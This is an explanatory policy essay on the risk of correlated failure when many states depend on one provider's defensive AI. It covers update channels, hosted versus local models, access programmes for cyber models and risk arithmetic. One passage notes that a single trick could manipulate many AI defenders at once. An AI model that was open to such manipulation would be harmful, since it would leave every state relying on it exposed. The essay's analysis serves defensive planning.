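# Correlated failure when many states rely on one provider's defensive AI updates

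## How defensive AI reaches the states that use it

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence used to find and fix software flaws, detect intrusions into computer networks or screen for biological threats. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build the strongest systems, and governments, hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries have begun to rely on them. A provider is a company or other body that builds, runs and updates such a system. A dependent state is one whose public bodies or critical industries rely on a provider they do not control. When many states depend on one provider, a single fault or break-in there could harm all of them on the same day.

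Correlated failures tend to occur together because they have a common cause, which is a single fault or act that makes several otherwise separate systems fail. For example, a hundred homes might each run a freezer off their own generator, with each generator having a 1% chance per year of failing for long enough to spoil the food. On average one home a year loses its food, and the chance that ten or more homes lose it in the same year is below one in ten million. If all hundred freezers instead run off one substation, which also has a 1% chance per year of a long outage, the average loss is still one home a year. But all hundred homes lose their food at once, about once a century, and no neighbor has a working freezer to lend. A better substation, with a 0.1% chance of failing per year, would cut the average loss tenfold, but an outage would still spoil the food in all hundred homes.

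### What security software does

Security software checks files as they arrive on a computer, monitors what running programs do, and compares both with signs of known attacks. When it finds a match, it blocks the program, isolates the file or alerts staff. A large organisation installs a small security program called a sensor on every laptop and server, and manages all the sensors from one console.

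An ordinary program, such as a word processor, has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use memory or write to the disk, while code inside the kernel can access everything directly. Security software often places part of itself in the kernel because an attacker with administrator rights can switch off an ordinary program or hide from it. A kernel component also loads before most malicious software can run, and it can block an operation before it completes.

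A fault in a kernel component can do more damage than a fault in an ordinary program. If a word processor tries to read memory that does not exist, the operating system closes it and keeps running, but the same error in a kernel component crashes the whole machine. If that component loads at startup, the machine can crash again at every restart until somebody repairs it, often by hand, as happened to Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024.

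Attackers change their tools constantly, so a sensor with month-old information misses newer attacks. Providers typically release new program code every few weeks. Between those releases, often several times a day, they send detection content, which is data the installed software uses to recognize attacks. AI is increasing the pace further. The policy researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that an attacker with a capable model can find a flaw before a patch exists and quickly produce attack code. They cite a British government assessment that the cyber capabilities of AI models double every four months.

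### One update, from source code to installation

Suppose a provider's AI model finds a flaw in the provider's own sensor. A developer or the model itself writes a change to the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and a colleague reviews it. The build system, a set of machines, then fetches the changed source code, adds libraries that other people wrote, and compiles everything into the program users install. That program is in machine code, which few people can read. An intruder who controls the build system can add a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives an attacker access or control, and a reviewer who reads only the source code will not see it. Attackers got into the products of the software company SolarWinds this way in 2020.

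After testing, the provider signs the file. Code signing uses a private key, which the provider keeps secret, and a matching public key, which every sensor carries. The provider's machines compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anybody alters a single bit, and sign that fingerprint with the private key. A sensor can use the public key to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and still fits the file. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody changed it afterwards. It does not show that the file works or is clean. If an intruder added a backdoor during the build, the provider signs it with the rest of the file.

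The provider then copies the signed file to distribution servers, and sensors around the world fetch it. The provider can release the file to everyone at once or use a staged rollout, releasing it to a small group first and to more users only if no fault appears. Each sensor checks the signature, saves the file and loads it with the sensor's own high privileges. On most machines, this happens without a user's approval. The whole path from the provider's source code or model to the user's machine is called the update channel, and it can deliver an attack as efficiently as a repair. The NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, first spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program.

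Detection content takes a shorter route because it is data and doesn't need compiling. The route is even shorter for an AI model that runs on the provider's servers. Once the provider loads a new version, every customer's next request goes to it. Customers receive no file, so they have no signature to check and can't delay the update unless the provider agrees to keep the old version running.

### Outputs, hosted services and local models

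A provider can share defensive AI with a state by handing over finished outputs, hosting a service, or letting the state run the model on its own computers. How much the state gives up depends heavily on the method.

*Finished outputs* include patches, detection rules and alerts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prefers this form for its strongest models to limit misuse. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a user with direct access can try to steer a model towards an attack, while a user who receives only a patch has much less room to do so. In its Claude Security product, for example, the model scans code that the customer owns and returns each flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch before it goes in.

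That approval step determines what the provider can change without the state's consent. If staff approve each item, the provider controls only what it sends and when, but if sensors install detection rules automatically, it can change how the state's machines behave at any time. If the provider fails, installed patches keep working and existing rules still catch the attacks they were written for. New patches and rules stop arriving, however, so protection weakens over days and weeks as attackers adopt new methods.

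With a *hosted service*, the state's staff or software send requests to a model on machines that the provider or a cloud company runs. The provider can replace the model, tighten its filters, raise the price or close the account. Security teams can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for models with fewer restrictions, but the company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also change the terms for everybody. From 15 December 2026, its basic tier will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect, and workspaces that do not meet the requirements will become inactive. Anthropic also keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, and if a ministry scans its own code, that data includes a record of the code's weaknesses. If the service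 fails, every task waiting for an answer from the model stops at once.

A *local model* runs on computers that the state controls. The state holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unless the software contains a remote switch, the provider can change the model only when the state installs a new version. If the provider disappears, the model keeps working but gets no more updates from it. The state needs its own hardware and skilled staff, and usually has to accept a weaker model. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest cyber models only as hosted services or through products built on them. A state that wants a local model therefore has to use one from a developer that publishes its weights. Many of these developers are Chinese, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones.

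Many states will get these models through a security vendor. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt stress that access to a model does not defend anything until somebody connects it to real systems and daily routines, and that many hospitals and utilities lack the people to do this. Vendors can fill that gap. OpenAI set up a partner programme in June 2026 that lets security vendors build its GPT-5.5 model, with cyber access, into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A government that buys from three vendors could therefore rely on the same model in all three products without knowing it.

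### Which governments have the strongest models

The current pattern began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged the model too risky for general release and gave it to a small group of defenders. The twelve launch members, which included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, all have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations also received access. OpenAI began a tiered programme for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model the same month. It briefed US federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United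 States). Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

By early June, few governments had access to these models. US agencies had Mythos, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described a worry that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for their cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The company did not name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*,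 citing the Financial Times, listed fifteen of the countries: the four US allies in Five Eyes, eight countries in continental Europe, and India, Japan and South Korea. None of the fifteen is in Africa or Latin America. The added organisations were mostly companies and other operators, so a country's presence on the list does not mean that its government had Mythos.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with strong safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. A single directive therefore took the same tools away from users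 all over the world. Anthropic's older models stayed on, which gave customers a limited fallback.

A group of US companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 first, on 26 June; the Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union waited longer than most. Anthropic had offered it access in early June after weeks of talks, but the directive blocked that within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, about three months late, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. By then Mythos 5.1 existed, but it remained closed to the agency for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*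 (2026). Even within the US government, parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, lost Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

Access has since widened but is still restricted. In October Anthropic replaced its invitation list with three tiers that organisations can apply for. Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, are among those eligible for the middle tier. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the top tier, which is meant for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. According to an October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company weighs the applicant's legal environment, the risk that somebody diverts the capability and the risk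 that a government compels access, any of which can count against the applicant. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This could matter a good deal for states, since some, including Britain and Australia, run their national cybersecurity centre inside an intelligence agency.

As of December 2026, Anthropic offers its newest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, only to organisations that have passed this vetting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group of approved customers and says it will extend access to the rest of its restricted Daybreak Red programme. Access is restricted because these models can build working attacks. In tests reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and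 built working attacks for 948 of them. A government that fails the vetting can still buy the public models, which review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts but will not confirm whether an attacker could use a flaw.

### Offers of AI in return for restraint

All of these are company programmes under US law, and none of them asks a government to give up building frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. Some writers on AI governance have proposed that states do this in exchange for benefits. Their usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, in return, keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI. Member states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of safe systems with states that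 would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Defensive AI is an obvious benefit to offer, because a state that gives up frontier development will worry about attacks from states that continue it.

No treaty or other arrangement in force obliges a provider to use AI to defend a state that has accepted limits on its own AI development, so any account of how such an arrangement would fail is inferred from other cases. The closest current diplomatic proposal is probably the "trusted partners" scheme for access to leading AI capabilities, which came up at the 2026 G7 summit and, as Chatham House describes it, would cover only certain countries. Governments can also bargain individually, offering a US or Chinese company public data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for access, but Chatham House warns that such alignment does not guarantee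 access to the best models in a crisis.

A state that gives up frontier development in exchange for defensive AI also gives up the option of building a replacement if the supply stops. It would therefore need a firmer commitment than the offer the EU received in June 2026, which came from the company alone and lasted only days. It would need to know which form of sharing it was getting, and whether the promise bound the provider's home government as well as the provider.

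## The case that shared dependence is the danger

Some security researchers argue that heavy reliance on one supplier is dangerous even when the supplier is good at its job. The best-known statement of this view, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that Microsoft's Windows threatened national security because almost everybody used it. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper called this a monoculture, a farming term that here means a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, but stressed that its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

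In their account, an attack can threaten a whole society by hitting something unique, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by spreading through ordinary machines that all have the same weakness. A government can find and heavily guard its unique systems, but not every office computer. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread so fast through Windows computers because the next target was largely predictable.

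Geer and colleagues also explained why spare equipment does not solve the problem. A hospital can protect itself against a random generator breakdown by keeping a second generator, but a second computer with the same flaw gives no protection against an attack that can reach both. The hospital needs a different kind of computer. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government, and said their argument would apply to any supplier as dominant as Microsoft.

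A worm passes from victim to victim, so every machine that resists it slows it down, but a bad update goes directly from the provider to each customer. Reliability engineers call the first a cascading failure and the second a common cause failure. The 2003 report is mostly about cascades, so applying it to a provider of defensive AI requires an extra step of reasoning.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 largely supplied that step. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* linked it to the 2003 report, but noted that this time the software that harmed the computers was there to defend them. The outage also exposed a weakness in the 50% limit. CrowdStrike had only 18.5% of the market for software that protects individual computers in the second quarter of 2023, so a similar limit on security vendors would not have applied to it.

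### Why customers end up with the same supplier

*The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) blames market incentives for the persistence of risky concentration. A supplier of business software earns more by embedding itself deeply in its customers' networks and running as leanly as possible. Spare capacity and slow, careful releases cost money now, while the failure they would prevent may never happen. If it does, the supplier pays for only a fraction of the damage. Its share price recovers, lawsuits are settled and insurance covers part of the loss. Customers have a similar incentive to go without backup systems, which also reduce this year's profit.

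Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report with six others, but by 2024 his emphasis had moved from one giant company to the hundreds of little-known ones that each do a small, essential job. The CrowdStrike outage cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and took down emergency call systems, and most of the people it affected had probably never heard of the company.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, puts more of the blame on weak competition law in *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and Digital Monoculture* (2024). It reports that three companies control half the market for software that protects individual computers. It also says that vendors sell a bundle of services cheaply, make it hard to switch to a rival, and later raise the price.

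EFF also compares two CrowdStrike updates from 2024. In April, an update disrupted computers running Debian and Rocky Linux, two versions of the Linux operating system. Few organisations ran CrowdStrike on those systems, so hardly anybody noticed. Three months later, a bad update hit Windows 10 and 11, and airlines, hospitals and broadcasters came to a standstill. The two updates had similar effects on each machine, so the difference in damage came mostly from who the customers were and how many of them there were.

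States may be no better than companies at avoiding shared dependence. Suppose two defensive products each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and one already protects nineteen other states. A procurement office that compares them on reliability will see no difference. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told The New Republic that individual organisations would struggle to resist the savings from using a few vendors, and that reducing concentration would probably require government action. Dependent states would have to act jointly, because none of them has authority over a provider in another country.

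### What AI defenders could add

The literature on Microsoft and CrowdStrike focused on shared code. An AI defender also makes decisions, so customers of the same model may get the same bad ones. Lohn (2025) warns in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if one or a few AI systems provide defensive services, a weakness in their techniques or preferred settings could expose many targets at once.

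For example, a model that configures networks for twenty governments might tend to set them up to trust a certain kind of internal connection. An attacker who discovers this in one ministry then knows what to try in the other nineteen countries, even if every network runs different software. Programmers also repeat mistakes when they copy the same flawed examples from the same websites, but a model that does a larger share of the work repeats its mistakes more widely.

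Lohn points to two further problems. AI systems can often be manipulated in similar ways, so a trick that deceives one defender may deceive others. AI may also replace the manual controls and human skills that an organisation would need if the AI failed.

Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, notes that cybersecurity already depends on a handful of suppliers, and suggests that AI could reduce shared failures if its operators told it to vary its designs. Varying the designs might work well against repeated bad settings, but it would not help customers whose provider goes offline or loses control of the model to an intruder. Separately, researchers can measure whether models from different companies also make the same mistakes.

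### Twenty states and one provider

To illustrate what shared dependence changes, suppose twenty states each have a 5% chance of losing their defences in a given year. Nobody has estimated this chance for real states.

If the failures are independent, the expected number of states that fail is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The variance, which measures how much the number varies around that average, is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95. At least one state fails in 64% of years, but usually few others fail in the same year. The chance that all twenty fail in the same year is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶.

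Now suppose that all twenty states depend on one provider and fail only when it fails. In 95% of years no state loses its defences, and in 5% all twenty do. The expected number per year is still 1, but the variance is 0.05 × (20 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0 − 1)² = 19, twenty times as large as before, and the chance that all fail together rises from practically zero to 5%.

If harm adds up, so that ten failures are ten times as bad as one, the two arrangements are equally harmful on average. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten are a hundred times as bad as one, expected harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its average. This gives 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 with independent failures and 19 + 1 = 20 with a shared cause, although each state's own risk is 5% in both cases. The argument against sharing a provider therefore depends heavily on whether harm grows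 faster than the number of states that fail.

### Why failing together could be worse

One reason shared dependence may be dangerous is that a failure in the provider's updates can hit many allied states at once. Allies that could have lent analysts and equipment, or warned about attackers, would then be busy with their own defence.

Specialists are also scarce. Suppose one team can restore one state a week. If 20 states fail at widely separate times, each waits one week, for a total of 20 weeks without defences. If they all fail together, the first waits one week and the last waits 20, for a total of 210 weeks. When repairs are limited by the number of repair teams, total waiting time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of states that fail. This is a poor estimate if the provider can repair every state with one corrected update, although after the CrowdStrike outage staff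 had to fix many machines by hand.

An aggressor may also take advantage of a shared failure. Lohn notes that attackers can usually choose their moment, such as a cold week in winter for an attack on a power grid. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, warned that professionals hide among constant amateur attacks and wait until the time suits them. When failures are independent, an aggressor who moves against one exposed state still faces others whose defences work, but a shared failure exposes all of them. An aggressor who caused the failure can also prepare its next move in advance.

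Some evidence suggests that harm rises less steeply than the square of the number of victims. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, cite industry figures showing that the median security incident at a single organisation cost $77,200, while the median incident involving several cost $999,500, or 13 times as much. The larger incidents affected about eight other organisations for each one where they began. Nine victims therefore cost 13 times as much as one, rather than the 81 times that the square would predict.

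Those figures fit a curve in which harm grows with the number of victims raised to the power of about 1.2. On that curve, expected harm in the twenty-state example rises from 1.1 to 1.8, far less than tenfold. Harm appears to grow faster in the worst incidents, since at the 95th percentile those involving several organisations cost 26 times as much as those involving one. Commercial losses also leave out what a hostile state might do while its targets have no defences, which is arguably the main worry.

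Geer, Jardine and Leverett also warn that the yearly chance of failure may not stay at 5%. Attackers go where the reward is largest, so a provider with more customers attracts more attacks. A provider that stops 99.9% of attacks has only about a 1% chance of stopping 4,600 in a row. If a small organisation faces just one attack and has a 75% chance of stopping it, it is safer with that provider only if the provider faces 287 attacks or fewer.

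This probably makes large providers look worse than they are, because it treats each attack as an independent chance of success and each success as a total defeat. The paper itself notes that several barriers in a row reverse this effect, since an attacker must get through all of them. It also acknowledges that large providers often protect small customers better than those customers could protect themselves.

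### When only some failures are shared

Even states with the same provider would have some failures of their own, from a stolen password, say, or a badly configured network. Engineers often handle such mixtures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it splits the failure rate of each component, λ, into two parts:

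λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

A fraction β of a component's failures come from a common cause, and the rest happen separately. If β is 10%, each state's 5% yearly risk splits into a 0.5% chance of a failure that hits all twenty states and a 4.5% chance of a failure of its own. All twenty then fail together about once in 200 years.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Expected number failing | Variance | Chance that all twenty fail | Expected harm, if it grows with the square |
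|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.95 | practically zero | 1.95 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.67 | 0.5% | 3.67 |
| 30% | 1 | 6.17 | 1.5% | 7.17 |
| 100% | 1 | 19 | 5% | 20 |

With β at 10%, the event that hits every state causes a tenth of the failures but more than half of the expected harm (2 of the 3.67). A state could therefore run its own networks well, trace almost all of its failures to local causes, and still face its largest danger from the provider.

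It is hard to know which value of β to use. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives β values between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. An older checklist goes up to 30% for a design that scores worst on every question. Both checklists are meant for industrial equipment, such as a pair of pressure sensors on the same pipe.

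A common cause failure needs a root cause, such as a bug, and a coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to it. Typical coupling factors include shared software, design, maintenance staff and procedures. States that take automatic updates from one provider would have most of these in common and, unlike pressure sensors, would have enemies searching for them. For such states, 10% seems more likely to be too low than too high, but this is a judgement, since no such arrangement exists to provide data.

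### Whether a shared product means a shared failure

In the beta-factor model, a common cause always takes down every component. Critics of the monoculture argument doubt that this happens with computers. One of them, Schneier (2010), who helped write the 2003 report, pointed out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Two computers with the same operating system can have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The CrowdStrike outage also looks small by this measure. It hit less than 1% of Windows machines, according to a Microsoft figure cited in the Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability Cybersecurity The Fateful Tradeoff Underlying the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024).

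Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, had already answered part of this objection. Geer considers machines a monoculture if enough of them share a weakness, even if they are not identical, and people may not find out how many is enough until they have passed that number. The outage supports this reply, since the failure of less than 1% of machines stopped airlines and hospitals. The affected computers belonged largely to organisations that other people depend on, the same ones a state would want defensive AI to protect.

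The differences on Schneier's list would also help less against a bad update than against a worm. Firewalls and antivirus programs guard against outside attackers, but an update comes from a source the computer already trusts. Some of the differences on the list are in the security software itself, and these shrink as more states adopt the same provider.

The objection still matters, because a fault could easily hit some dependent states and miss others. The binomial failure rate model, which dates from 1977, allows for this by assuming that a shock reaches the whole group but each component fails only with a certain probability. Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of occurring each year and disables each state's defences with a probability of one half. Each state's yearly risk is still 5%, but expected harm on the squared scale is 10.5, far above the 1.95 for independent failures. If instead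 a shock has a 50% chance of occurring each year and disables only one state in ten on average, expected harm is 2.9. Differences between states therefore reduce expected harm much more if they confine a typical fault to a few states than if half still fail.

Schneier argued in his 2010 essay that diversity is expensive, that two systems are little better than one, and that each additional system gives attackers another way in. He did not deny that monocultures are dangerous, but he concluded that protecting existing infrastructure matters even more than diversifying it.

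## The case for accepting one strong provider

Some security experts think one strong provider can be safer than many weak ones, even if its rare failures hit every customer at once. They argue that a large provider sees attacks on all its customers, can repair a flaw once for everybody, and can protect states that could not build a comparable defence. They also argue that the outages that worry critics come from careless releases, which a provider can correct without anybody splitting up the market.

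### Why identical systems can be easier to defend

Setting up a computer securely is difficult, and few people do it well. Schneier argued in 2010 that one operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have configured. Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not the Schneier of the 2003 report) went further in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) and called the usual view of monocultures misleading. They concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defence when its owner combines it with automated diversity, which makes copies of one program differ internally.

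The two had examined the question in October 2007 at a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) reported that the answer depends on the kind of attack.

A configuration attack exploits a mistake by whoever set up the machine, such as leaving a default password unchanged. Uniformity helps here because experts can concentrate on getting one setup right, whereas if every machine is different, at least one is almost certainly set up wrong. The participants believed that such mistakes were the main weakness at the time, though they had no data to confirm it. A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, and a monoculture makes it worse because an attack that works on one machine works on all of them. A trust attack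 exploits the fact that machines on the same network trust each other more than they trust outsiders, and diversity is a disadvantage against it.

Suppose a ministry's network contains four kinds of computer, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each kind. The chance of breaking into at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, compared with 5% if all the computers are alike. If the computers trust one another, breaking into one may be enough to reach the rest. Birman and Schneider described this risk when they wrote that diversity multiplies the attacks that can compromise some platform somewhere in the system. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) also found in simulations that diversity did not always make a network safer, and that the result depended largely on how secure each alternative program was.

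That is a good reason for a single ministry not to use many security products, but a weaker reason for twenty states to share one, because breaking into one country's finance ministry usually gives an intruder no automatic way into another's. For separate states, using different products probably means more break-ins in total but fewer that affect all of them.

### How automated diversity works

Many attacks that exploit software errors work only if the attacker knows where a piece of code or data sits in the computer's memory. Automated diversity randomly rearranges a program when a machine compiles or loads it, so every copy does the same job but has a different internal layout. An attacker who has studied one copy will then aim at the wrong place in another. According to a figure Schneider cites, the attack typically stops after two to four instructions. Windows Vista, then new, already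 rearranged the operating system this way. Other methods scramble the codes for the processor's instructions or the way a program stores values.

The protection is only probable, since an attacker may guess the secret layout. A failed attack also tends to crash the program, so the method prevents a break-in but causes an outage, which is little help to an air force that needs its command systems to stay on. The data left by a crash can also reveal the layout.

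Automated diversity has a more basic limit for a shared provider, because it changes how a program is laid out but not what it does. If an update contains a backdoor or a logic error, every rearranged copy will contain it too. The workshop did not discuss bad updates, and mentioned patch management only as one of the benefits of uniformity that it was leaving aside.

Schneider's report did come close to the problem when it discussed software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. It advised caution because an attacker who takes control of that software also controls every server on it. A provider that can update the defences of twenty states is more like that software than like the Air Force's desktops.

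### What a provider gains from having many customers

Using identical systems can make attacks easier to detect. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program monitor for attacks together and alert the rest when one detects something. Andrew Plato, a security consultant, writes in *Software Monocultures* that a computer behaving strangely is much easier to spot among hundreds that are otherwise the same.

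A provider with customers in many countries can use what it learns from an attack in one to protect the others. If an attacker tries a new method on a hospital in Poland in the morning, the provider could send a detection rule to Portugal by the afternoon. National teams can also exchange warnings, but each sees only its own country's attacks and has to decide what it may pass on. In June 2025 Microsoft began offering European governments free AI-based intelligence about attacks. The offer covers all 27 EU members, the countries waiting to join, the UK and several others.

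A single repair to widely used software can also protect many states. By late May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in such software. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an attack that would have let a criminal forge the certificate of a bank's website and make a fake site look genuine. The library's developers had to write only one patch. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them vendors whose code governments rely on. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

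However, finding a flaw does not repair it. Open-source projects had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company said that most were still within the usual 90-day window, but also that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company would not release details. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public records did not account for all of the 421 fixes it claimed, although VulnCheck still considered such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

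Even a perfect record of repairs would not show that states should depend on one provider's updates. The wolfSSL patch protects everyone who installs it, even if they have never dealt with Anthropic. A state can benefit from a foreign provider that is very good at finding flaws without letting it change anything on government computers. Speed is the advantage that does require a connection, because detecting an attack in one country and blocking it in another within hours takes sensors in both.

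### States that cannot build their own defence

The argument from scale is strongest for states with few specialists. Estonia has been defending itself against a much larger adversary since 2007. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), a group of Estonian officials, company experts and academics, warn that most nations now face more attacks than they can handle.

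In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 31% of respondents had little confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyber incident, up from 26% a year earlier. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The survey measured opinions rather than actual defences, but staff shortages follow a similar pattern. According to ITEdgeNews' *World Economic Forum Warns of Growing Threats to Digital*, 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa lack enough cybersecurity talent.

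Refusing a shared provider may leave a state in this position with old software and a few overworked staff, which is not a healthy diversity of defences. But the strongest providers do not yet serve many such states. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's June expansion left out Africa and Latin America.

### Outages as a problem of careless releases

Roslyn Layton, who writes on technology policy, defended large security vendors in *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), an essay published shortly after the outage. Layton accepts that wide use of a few products makes a failure larger, but argues that the same concentration protects customers every day, which nobody notices. A company has no army to defend it against another state's hackers, so it buys the best product it can find. Layton adds that breaking up the vendors would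 not remove the flaws in their software, and that breaches and glitches might become more frequent with more vendors.

Layton also cites Birman and Schneider in support, which stretches their argument. They studied identical software on one organisation's computers, not a market with few sellers.

Layton prefers better engineering as the remedy. Jason Arbon, who used to lead software testing at Google, told Layton that an airport with a well-managed rollout would have lost only a few machines, because the update would have gone to a few kiosks first and stopped when those kiosks did not respond. He also recommended keeping as little of the product as possible inside the operating system.

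Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, agreed in August 2024 that vendors can often prevent widespread outages. They stressed that data needs as much care as program code, and gave the example of an ice cream shop whose app crashes when somebody adds "Cookies 'n Cream" to the menu. The apostrophe, which no earlier flavour had, triggers a hidden bug in unchanged code. Detection content can trigger hidden bugs in a sensor in the same way. But the staff also warned that dominant firms can create single points of failure for entire industries.

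Some of these corrections have since happened without a breakup. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes new rules that require security vendors in Microsoft's partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft also began giving vendors a way to run their products outside the Windows kernel, and announced a tool that can send repairs to computers that no longer start. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new requirements. This is good evidence for Layton's side. Concentration even helped, because every vendor that sells protection for Windows needs Microsoft's cooperation.

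Competition did not prevent the outage either. The Internet Governance Project attributes the crowded market for Windows security software partly to pressure from European competition regulators. After that pressure, Microsoft gave outside security companies access to the kernel, which allowed more companies to compete but also increased the number whose software could crash Windows.

Layton's claim that the market corrects itself is less convincing. CrowdStrike's share price fell by a quarter, and Delta Air Lines sought $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. But an insurer put the losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, more than ten times what Delta sought, which fits Raghavan and Schneier's point about who pays for such failures. A government or a treaty could address this problem and keep the single provider by making careful releases a condition of the contract.

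### A break-even for twenty states

A shared provider can fail only so often before its customers would be better off alone. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that each of twenty states, defending itself, has a 20% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others. Sharing a provider cuts this chance to 2% but adds a probability *q* that a common event disables all twenty.

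Alone, the expected number of states that fail is 20 × 0.20 = 4. With the provider, all twenty fail with probability *q*, and otherwise 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 fail on average:

20*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 19.6*q*

Sharing is better as long as this is below 4, which requires *q* to be below 3.6 ÷ 19.6, or about 18%. Even if the provider failed everybody once every five or six years, sharing would still lead to fewer failures in total.

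If harm grows with the square of the number that fail, expected harm is again the variance plus the square of the average. For states on their own, this is 20 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 4² = 19.2. With the provider, it is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.4² = 0.552 in a year without a common event, and 20² = 400 in a year with one. Sharing is then better if

400*q* + 0.552(1 − *q*) < 19.2

which requires *q* to be below 18.648 ÷ 399.448, or about 4.7%. That is one common event every 21 years. On the gentler curve that fits commercial losses, with a power of 1.2, the limit is about 14%.

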